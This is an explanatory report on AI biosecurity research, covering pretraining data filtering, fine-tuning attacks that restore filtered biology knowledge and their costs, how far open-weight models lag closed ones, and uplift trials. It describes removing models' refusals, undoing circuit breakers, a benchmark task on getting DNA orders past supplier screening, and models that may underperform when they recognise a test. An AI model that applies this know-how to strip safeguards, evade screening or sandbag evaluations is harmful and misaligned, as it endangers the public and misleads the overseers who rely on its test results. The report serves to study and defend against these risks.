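Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all of the text. For the others, they listed 6,178 specialist terms and picked out every document that contained at least two of them.

The strong filter discarded all these documents, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program restored the documents that looked harmless, so 5% of the total was discarded. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

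The researchers tested the models on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the benchmark that Dombrowski and colleagues used for stripped Llama and Qwen models. Many of its questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% right, and three other models scored 50% to 55% when given only the options. The researchers therefore also reported scores without the 405 questions that all three of those models guessed correctly. In another version, they did not show the model the options together, and instead checked which one it gave the highest probability.

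| Model | All questions | Without the guessable ones | Options not shown | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 34% | 27% | 58% |

General ability is the average of four tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, and filtering didn't lower it noticeably. (The strong filter cost about two points on the broadest of the four.)

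After correcting for guessing, which alone would score 25%, the unfiltered model scored about 24% in the second column and the filtered models about half that. With the options hidden, the unfiltered model answered about 15% of the questions correctly and the filtered models almost none. The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen too few exam questions. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by two points each, so the filtered model's lower score seems to reflect a real lack of knowledge.

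The unfiltered model didn't know much either, since the researchers stopped training it once it passed 50% on the full benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 72% on all the questions, 65% without the guessable ones and 46% with the options hidden. The filters therefore had fairly little knowledge to keep out. Llama's scores are also a reason for some caution about the accuracy figures for stripped models in earlier studies, which came from the full set of questions.

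### How much retraining the filtered models withstood

The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on papers about the missing subject. The training ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than any earlier published test of this kind they knew of. According to *Deep Ignorance*, attackers can undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps, so the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant.

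The difference between knowledge and willingness to answer is especially clear when models are retrained on harmless data. Such retraining weakened refusals in the Llama and Qwen models described earlier. *Deep Ignorance* retrained its own models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working. The filtered models' biology scores didn't change, because encyclopedia articles on other subjects don't contain the virology left out of their training.

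Filtering does much less to prevent a model from becoming willing to answer harmful requests. The same researchers tested a smaller model whose developers had removed toxic and harmful text from its training data. It was only slightly harder to retrain to answer harmful requests than an unfiltered version, and it complied more readily when the prompt included examples. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but fails for general habits such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

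The researchers also tried training the models on false biology, but this did not protect them better than filtering alone. The false texts often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

### What the retraining would cost

*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that an attacker who can manage 100 steps of retraining can probably manage several thousand, because the extra computing is cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full retraining run took about 10 hours on a single Nvidia H200 processor and cost roughly $50. Training the original model took more than 15,000 processor-hours.

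*Deep Ignorance* describes its models as resisting the 10,000 steps of training, while Maiwald and colleagues treat those steps as the most training needed to recover the lost performance. Either way, the computing costs little, so any remaining protection must come from the attacker's lack of data or skill.

Obtaining the training data might be an obstacle. The researchers used a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers, whose makers had spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a suitable collection could require tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless stand-in. That's plausible, but the $200,000 also paid for writing the test questions, so it is only a rough guide to what the texts alone would cost. Nobody has measured how the effort spent on such a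 collection relates to what a model learns from it.

Someone with the expertise to choose the right texts for fine-tuning may also need the model less. If so, filtering the training data would protect best against beginners, unless someone with more expertise retrains the model and publishes the new weights.

### Answers the model can look up

Filtered models can still use biological information given to them in the prompt. To test this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

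Circuit breaking helped, because models with that safeguard failed to use the abstract. But no model withstood retraining combined with access to the text, even with both circuit breaking and filtered data.

This is the main limit on filtering, and it matters more now that models can search the web. If an attacker connects a filtered model to a search engine, the model might look up what it hasn't learned.

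*Deep Ignorance* responds that if a search tool can find the information, the person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. Critics made the same point about the hackathon, and the researchers who ran it replied that a model also explains what a search finds. That reply applies here too.

It is unclear how well a filtered model would do this. The test gave each model the right passage, so it didn't measure whether the model could identify what to look for, choose between conflicting sources or detect that a source had left something out. The questions were also designed to be easy for a non-expert with the passage, so the test was closer to a test of reading comprehension than of biology. Finding the fault in a failed experiment usually takes background knowledge that no single abstract contains. A filtered model with a search engine might therefore do much worse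 at such work than a model that had learned the subject. OpenAI's browsing results for gpt-oss don't show whether this is true, because gpt-oss already had a lot of biological knowledge.

A closed model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage, because the developer could train the model without the dangerous material and give only trusted users access to a library that contains it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what text people give it.

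### Whether larger models would stay ignorant

gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the *Deep Ignorance* models, and Kimi K2 has about 145 times as many. No published experiment has trained models of that size with and without the dangerous texts. OpenAI's halving of the biology data for gpt-oss, which made no substantial difference, is a poor substitute because it left so much biology in. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed results so far that filtering can work but may depend on how developers carry it out, and they complain that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

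Experiments on smaller models suggest that filtering training data has a larger effect as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while withholding medicine, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. When they instead removed individual medical words and phrases, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing.

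They also found that filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. This is reassuring because some researchers had worried that a model must understand a dangerous subject to decline questions about it.

A subject that takes a lot of training to learn from scratch could still take little to add later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. A model with 113 million parameters needed 130,000 tokens, and one about nine times larger needed 100,000. The larger model's original training used about nine times as much text, so the amount needed for recovery fell more than tenfold as a share of that text.

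These quantities are tiny compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes much less text than learning enough facts to answer questions. The medical studies are therefore better evidence of how recovery changes with size than of how long a filtered model would continue to lack specific knowledge.

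Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger method than filtering. During the original training, they regularly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical texts they had removed. At about a billion parameters, this increased the amount of fine-tuning data needed to recover the knowledge 20-fold, and the advantage had grown with each increase in model size. Recovery still took only about 2 million tokens.

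Larger models could also be harder to keep from learning dangerous material, because every filter misses some documents and a model that learns more from each example may need only a few of them. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether such models need more extensive filtering. They also ask whether a capable model could work out dangerous facts from harmless texts that pass a filter.

### DNA and protein models

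Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. They can predict how a mutation will affect a virus, for example, and developers often publish their weights. The usual safeguard has been to leave certain viruses out of the training data.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applies it to Evo 2, a DNA model with 7 billion parameters. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. The researchers retrained the model on some of the missing viruses and tested it on others. When the test virus was a close relative, the model could predict its sequence about as well as the harmless sequences from its original training after less than an hour of retraining on one processor. With more distant relatives,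 much longer retraining improved predictions modestly in one case and barely at all in the other.

Predicting the effects of mutations took more computing time. About 29 processor-hours of retraining, which costs about $116 at $4 an hour, raised the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory results from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers also found useful information about the excluded viruses in Evo 2's internal calculations before any retraining, so the filter had not kept everything out.

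None of this made Evo 2 good at the task. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a summary by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes its predictions as too unreliable for easy misuse today. Influenza A was the only virus for which the researchers had data on deadliness. They also had no unfiltered version of Evo 2, so they used a different model for comparison, which makes it hard to tell how much the filter had achieved.

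The October 2026 study by Maiwald and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, but barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. At the prices they assume, the computing for this retraining cost about $1 at 150 million parameters, $15 at 650 million and between $47 and $79 at 3 billion.

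Maiwald and colleagues' larger models learned faster from each step of retraining, but they also had more to catch up on, and the second effect was bigger. The retraining needed for recovery, as a share of the original training, therefore grew with model size, which contradicts what Rathi and Radford found for medical text. One possible reason is that Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of original training, while the medical studies gave larger models more.

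They suggest that the cost could become a major obstacle for much larger models. From 650 million to 3 billion parameters, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size, and at that rate a model a hundred times larger would cost less than $8,000 to restore. The cost rose faster between 150 million and 650 million parameters, and at that rate the larger model would cost about $200,000. These estimates are guesses based on three sizes of one kind of model, each trained only once. But the attacker in OpenAI's study, with a seven-figure budget, could afford either amount.

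Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling the data. When they withheld data on only some families of viruses, the models did worse mostly on those families, and training on other viruses did little to make up for the missing data. An attacker would therefore need data on the particular family, but for proteins, most of the relevant data is already public.

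## How far behind closed models are open-weight models in biology?

Once someone has removed a model's refusals, how much it can help them depends mostly on how capable it already was. The best open-weight models seem to be about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to estimates from 2026. Those estimates are based on general ability or hacking skill, though, and the gap in biology could be different. There is much less evidence on biology. In the most direct comparison, the safety non-profit SaferAI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and found it a few months behind two leading closed models.

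### The main biology tests

Many of the accuracy figures for stripped models in earlier sections come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test. The best open-weight models of 2024 already scored about 85% on its biology questions, and many of them are easy to guess, so good models' scores can differ only within a fairly narrow range.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder. Its questions are about solving problems that come up in practical virology, and many include an image. Experts score about 22% and the leading models about 52%, according to the 2026 paper *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

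SecureBio also has three private tests, which *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists as the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and World Class Bio, a set of open-ended questions for specialists. Together with the VCT, these appear to be the tests that SecureBio ran on OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on them but makes the scores hard for outsiders to check.

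All of these tests consist of questions, whereas *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), also from SecureBio, gives models software tools to carry out tasks. It tested eight models on three tasks. The first is to design DNA fragments that a common laboratory method can join, and the second is to write code that makes a laboratory robot carry out that method. The third involves getting a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences.

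For comparison, they hired biologists who had a doctorate or similar industry experience and at least two years of programming in Python. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and couldn't use AI. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.33 on fragment design, 0.22 on the screening task and 0.20 on the robot task. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design in every run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same on the robot task.

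Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert, including the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The experts' low scores should be read with some caution, because only nine experts finished the robot task and some of their mistakes were in the programming rather than the biology. A skilled bench scientist who rarely writes code would probably do badly too.

The robot task is one of the few benchmark tasks that anyone has checked in a real laboratory. o4-mini, an older closed model from OpenAI, wrote scripts for a robot, and a person passed any error messages back to it. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. The model did better than in simulation, apparently because it received the error messages.

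The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. Now that both open-weight and closed models beat the experts on several tests, comparing them with experts no longer shows how far apart the models are.

### How to turn scores into a lag

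A lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Suppose the best closed model scores 40% in January, 50% in May and 60% in September, and an open-weight model released in September scores 50%. The lag is four months. If the open-weight model scores 45% instead, no closed model has exactly that score, but a straight line between the January and May results reaches 45% in March, so the lag is six months.

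A lag from a single test is fragile, because a few lucky answers can move it by months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, therefore combined 15 benchmarks taken by 35 models. It used item response theory, a method that exam boards use to work out from one set of results both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. On the scale CAISI uses for its charts, the chance that a model with ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* is

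p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − d)/400))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task succeeds half the time. If its ability is 400 points higher, its odds of success are ten to one, a probability of about 91%. CAISI calculates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which gives each model a single number to plot against its release date.

In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that number was about the same for GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, as for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The overall lag was therefore about six months. Each model's position has a margin of error, so the true lag could easily be a month or two shorter or longer.

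### The estimates outside biology

On CAISI's separate scale for hacking skills, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February 2026, only four months earlier. The report's estimate of GLM-5.2's lag therefore differs by skill.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking in more detail, with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The results appear below with CAISI's.

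| Tester | Skill | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

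In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind, so the lag has since narrowed. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated a lag of about four months on general capability. Epoch made that estimate before GLM-5.2 came out, and its index uses its own mix of tests, so both its figure and CAISI's six months could be right.

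None of these figures is specific to biology, and AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its results. CAISI's overall index isn't a good substitute. Five of its 15 benchmarks cover science and general knowledge, but none is only about biology. The index also gives each model a single ability score across all benchmarks, so a model that was excellent at maths but mediocre at virology would look fairly good.

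The lag in biology could be shorter than the general lag. Much of biology is in published papers and textbooks that any developer can train on, and a model doesn't need to keep a long project on track to answer a question about a failed experiment. The lag could also be longer, because developers of open-weight models put a lot of their effort into programming. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, describes a model built for coding, reasoning and work as an agent. Better reasoning probably helps with biology too, but not necessarily as much as it helps with programming.

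The estimated lag also depends on the starting date. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi writes that one can make a case that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, but only by counting from public release and leaving out Mythos-class models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. Counting from when a developer first has a closed model running makes every lag longer. The public release date is usually the relevant one for assessing misuse, but the earlier date is more useful for forecasting open models from closed ones.

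### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2, and what exists on newer models

SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. The Next Web, citing a TechCrunch report, describes GLM-5.2 as "only a few months behind" them. Its article doesn't include the scores or a separate figure for biology.

The phrase "a few months behind" is also ambiguous. It could describe GLM-5.2's whole lag at release, which would then be about three months. Or it could mean that GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from about three months before GPT-5.5. AISI's testers already had GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about two months before GLM-5.2 came out, so on that reading the lag would be about five months. Both figures are in line with the estimates for other skills, which is some reason to think that biology isn't a special case.

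GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology or hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Marshall and colleagues, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused a third of SecureBio's dangerous biology prompts. This is probably because SaferAI's biology tasks were dual-use, with both harmless and harmful applications, and so less obviously dangerous than SecureBio's prompts. CAISI saw the same pattern in hacking, where GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a clearly malicious purpose but never refused to work on an exploit when that was set as a technical task.

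CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biology questions and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were accurate. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, and in more detail, although it answered fewer than other Chinese models. A model could score higher on this test by giving more and longer answers, even if it knew no more biology.

Outside groups have tested newer open-weight models a good deal, but almost always on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found in a preliminary assessment that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and well short of the best closed models. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. The two institutes ran no biology tests. In September 2026, CAISI and Anthropic each published an assessment of the hacking skills of Z.AI's next model,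 GLM-5.3. In Anthropic's, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that models with skills like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its finding about capability is consistent with the lags that the two institutes measured.

This attention to hacking reflects current fears. Z.AI itself withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The fullest set of biology scores for current open-weight models is in the Beam report, which comes from a developer and covers Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. RAND found that open-weight models are comparable to frontier ones, but it did not name the models or give scores.

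### Easy tests hide the gap

GLM-5.2 can look level with the best closed models or far behind them, depending a lot on how hard the test is. The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Science, multiple-choice (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
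| Science, short answers (FrontierScience) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

All five models score close to the maximum on the maths test, so the scores show almost nothing about which is best. GPQA isn't much more informative, and on that test alone GLM-5.2 would look as good as Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 19 points and Mythos Preview by 38.

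Both science tests include biology. On FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scores about 5 points below GPT-5.5, which is within the margin of error, and 8.5 points below Mythos Preview, which is probably a real difference. CAISI ran only the olympiad half of that benchmark, which has short-answer questions. The gap might be wider on the other half, which has open-ended research problems closer to what a working biologist faces.

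Under CAISI's formula, easy questions barely distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. Suppose a closed model is 200 points more able than an open-weight one. On a hard task that the open-weight model solves half the time, the closed model succeeds about 76% of the time. On a task 800 points easier, the open-weight model succeeds 99.0% of the time and the closed one 99.7%. Showing a difference of two standard errors between them would take about 26 of the hard tasks, but more than 1,100 of the easy ones. A benchmark made up mostly of easy questions will make open-weight models appear to have caught up even when they haven't.

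Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) applied the same statistical method to biology benchmarks in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many of the tasks no longer distinguish between models, though a smaller set still does. Models' recent gains have come mostly on difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real-world danger.

If so, an average over a whole biology benchmark mixes many questions that every good model can answer with a smaller number that matter. Comparing models on the difficult tasks alone would give a better estimate of the lag, and would probably show a longer lag. But the link between those tasks and real danger is still a theory. Somebody chose them because they seemed to matter, and a task can be difficult for a model without being an obstacle for an attacker.

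There is a reasonably firm estimate of the lag for hacking but not for biology, mainly because good biology tests are scarce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* looked for a biology test that models haven't nearly maxed out, that other researchers have validated, and that is relevant to real risk. None of the candidates works as well for biology as the simulated network attack does for hacking. Models are approaching the maximum score on ProtocolQA, the troubleshooting test that OpenAI relied on for gpt-oss. The VCT still leaves considerable room for higher scores and seems the best available choice for tracking a lag over time.

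### When refusals look like inability

Closed models refuse more often, so a test that counts refusals as failures makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are, and can even make them appear to be ahead. In ABC-Bench, three of the newest closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) refused every version of the screening task, although the researchers had worded it to hide its purpose. The open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 mostly attempted it. If refusals counted as zero, both would outscore those three closed models on the benchmark's most worrying task.

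Liu and colleagues avoid this by leaving refused attempts out of the average and marking results as unreliable where a model refused at least half. This is the right correction, but it can't produce a score for a model that refused everything, so nobody can compute a lag on the screening task from these results. The claim that every model beat the median expert on every task can't cover those cases either.

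Partial refusals make scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 also refused more than half of the attempts at fragment design, and its perfect score comes from the rest, which may have been easier. SecureBio tested an unreleased model for a developer and, after correcting for refusals, found that it did about as well as frontier models at using AI tools to design proteins. But the model refused too often for a closer analysis.

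The usual way around this is to test closed models with their safeguards off. Developers can test helpful-only versions of their models, and they sometimes give outside testers access to them. CAISI had the filters around Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 switched off for its tests of ability, but every model it tested, including GLM-5.2, kept its refusal training. This hardly matters for maths and software, but it could in biology, because the model with the stricter refusal training would lose more points.

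Testing the closed model without safeguards is the right way to measure its skill, but the result is misleading about an attacker's options, because the public can only use that model with its safeguards on. An attacker choosing between GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed and the ordinary Claude Opus 4.7 might well get more help from GLM-5.2, even though Claude is more capable in biology. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI made this point to TechCrunch: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." For requests that closed models reliably refuse, open-weight models can be ahead in practice. This advantage disappears if the attacker can jailbreak the closed model, which is the more capable of the two.

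A model might also underperform on a test without refusing to answer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that recent models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that Claude Opus 4.6's dip in one uplift trial could be a result of this rather than a drop in ability. If closed models underperform in this way more than open-weight ones, the measured lag is too short, though nobody seems to know by how much.

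### Unequal tools and unequal effort

Testers rarely put the same work into every model. OpenAI, for example, compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with untuned rivals. The virology scores from that study also shouldn't be compared with the 52% that leading models now reach, because SecureBio had left out the questions that need an image.

Even the wording of the instructions can matter. CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.AI for its maths tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The best models differ by only a few points, so that is enough to make the lag look much longer or disappear. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. An attacker who spends weeks adjusting one model would probably do better than the testers did.

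Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* raises a strong but unproven suspicion that Z.AI heavily distilled GLM-5.2 from Claude Opus, and argues that distilled models do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones. This matters for biology because a project to cause harm would run into unusual problems that no benchmark covers. SecureBio's private tests should be less likely than public ones to overstate a distilled model's abilities, though a private question can still resemble a public one.

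Saturated tests, refusals scored as failures and distillation all tend to make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. Weak effort by testers makes them look further behind. There is no good way to combine these biases, but those that shorten the apparent lag seem more numerous and, on easier benchmarks, larger. So if the published estimates of the lag in general ability are wrong for biology, they seem somewhat more likely to be too short than too long.

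### Does the length of the lag matter?

Suppose a certain level of skill in biology is enough to make a model dangerous if misused. If closed models reach that level and open-weight models follow at a steady distance, then an open-weight model with that skill and no safeguards will eventually exist, and the lag determines only when.

Open-weight models may already have reached one level that developers take seriously, which OpenAI calls High capability in biology. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025. An open-weight model would have matched it in November 2025 if the lag is four months, in February 2026 if it is seven months, and in July 2026 if it is a full year. All of these dates have passed, so the difference between a four-month and a seven-month lag matters little to whether open-weight models have reached that level now.

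The lag in biology may be longer than the year assumed in this calculation, although nothing in SaferAI's results suggests so. ChatGPT agent was also a complete system with a browser and other tools, and someone using an open-weight model would have to assemble an equivalent. Treating a system as High is a judgement about how much it might help novices, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used closed models from about the same time, didn't support that judgement on its main measure.

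The length of the lag matters more for capability levels that no model has reached. Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.8 to be below its threshold for helping experts develop novel biological weapons. When a closed model reaches that threshold, the lag will be the time left before anyone can download a similar one. In its writing on hacking, AISI calls this preparation time, during which defenders can use the better closed models to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers have the same skills.

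Preparation is harder in biology than in software. A software company can release a patch in days, but changing how DNA suppliers check orders, or making and distributing a vaccine, is likely to take longer than four to seven months. A lag of that length may be long enough to finish measures already under way but too short to carry out new ones. If so, extending the lag from four months to seven would help a little, but much less than extending it to several years.

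The difference in skill between closed and open-weight models can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If closed models improve by 30 points a month on a scale like CAISI's, a six-month lag equals 180 points. If they improve twice as fast, the same lag equals 360 points. Defenders with access to closed models would then have a larger advantage over attackers with open-weight ones, but the open-weight models would also be improving twice as fast and would reach any fixed level of skill sooner.

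A steady lag makes open-weight models easier to predict, because testing a closed model with its safeguards off gives a rough forecast of what an open-weight model with its safeguards removed will be able to do some months later. If the general lag applies to biology, the closed models that Hong and colleagues used in mid-2025 probably had open-weight equals by early 2026. Repeating the trial with today's best closed models would give developers and governments some idea of what open-weight models will be able to do in 2027, before anyone publishes the weights.

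## Do stripped open-weight models help people achieve more?

Nobody knows, because no published controlled trial appears to have compared people using a stripped open-weight model with people who had only the web. The scores and lags described so far come from tests of models working alone. In 2024 Meta tested whether Llama 3, an open-weight model, helped people plan attacks and found no significant uplift, but it didn't make clear whether the model's refusals had been turned off. Hong and colleagues found that closed models from mid-2025 did not help novices complete a sequence of laboratory tasks, though they may have helped a little with single tasks. Open-weight models have probably caught up with them since, so the trial is some guide to how much open-weight models could help.

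### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Meta describes its trial in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations.

The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had the 70-billion- or 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code, and a searchable collection of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. This set-up was much better than the 2023 hackathon's, where people typed questions into a chatbot with no added tools.

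Specialists scored each plan on four stages of an attack, from obtaining an agent to delivering it. They judged scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and chance of success. To reduce differences between their scores, they went through rounds of scoring and discussion (a Delphi process). Meta then combined the scores into one figure per plan.

The teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher. This held for each model size, and for the biological and chemical scenarios separately. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

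It's hard to know how much this result shows. Meta doesn't report the number of teams, their scores or a margin of error. It ran a preliminary study to check that the sample was large enough, but doesn't say how large an effect the trial could have detected, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to report. The biology results come from fewer teams than the overall result, so they are weaker evidence of no effect. Dombrowski and colleagues' complaint that Meta had published neither the methods nor the results of its tests is about half right for Llama 3.

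Meta also doesn't say whether the model's refusals were active. When Dombrowski and colleagues sent openly harmful requests to the 405-billion-parameter Llama, it complied with 3% of them as released and 80% once stripped. If Meta's teams used the released version, they may have got little help with the most sensitive parts of their plans, and the trial would be weak evidence about people who strip the model first. But the teams could have worded their questions innocently, which seems to work fairly well on Llama models. If Meta instead supplied a helpful-only version, the trial came close to testing a stripped model, and its result is decent evidence that a stripped Llama 3 would have added little to such plans in 2024.

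### What the laboratory trial found

Hong and colleagues tested whether people could do the work, and their trial is much better documented. The 153 novices had a laboratory, a list of goals and an inventory that included materials they didn't need, but no instructions. The table shows the share who completed each task. Most of the figures come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

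| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants. It was significant among those who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

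Finishing the core sequence meant succeeding at both the virus task and the DNA task, because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the group with models would have managed both. The actual shares were about three times as high in the internet group and nearly twice as high in the group with models. Success seems to have clustered in a handful of capable people, and one or two more of them in either group would have changed the headline result.

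### What the wide interval allows

In a pooled analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

Suppose 12% of people can do a task with only the internet, as with producing the virus. At the bottom of the interval, about 9% would manage it with AI. The central estimate implies 17%, and the top of the interval 31%. So the results are compatible with models that get in the way slightly, and also with models that more than double the number of people who succeed. (On an easy task the ratio can't be that high. If 55% succeed without AI, it can't exceed 1.8.)

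The raw comparison of 4 finishers with 5 is consistent with anything from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models to finish. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

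The interval is still useful because it shows that the mid-2025 models almost certainly gave novices less than a fivefold uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would correspond to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That link is only a judgement, though, and the forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in the original trial.

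### Applying the result to open-weight models

An open-weight model that has caught up with the trial's closed models would probably give novices about as much help with the same tasks.

The researchers had the filters around the models switched off, but they don't report removing the models' refusal training. The tasks were harmless, so the models probably seldom refused, and refusals shouldn't have affected the results much. For the same reason, the trial can't show what people gain when someone removes that training.

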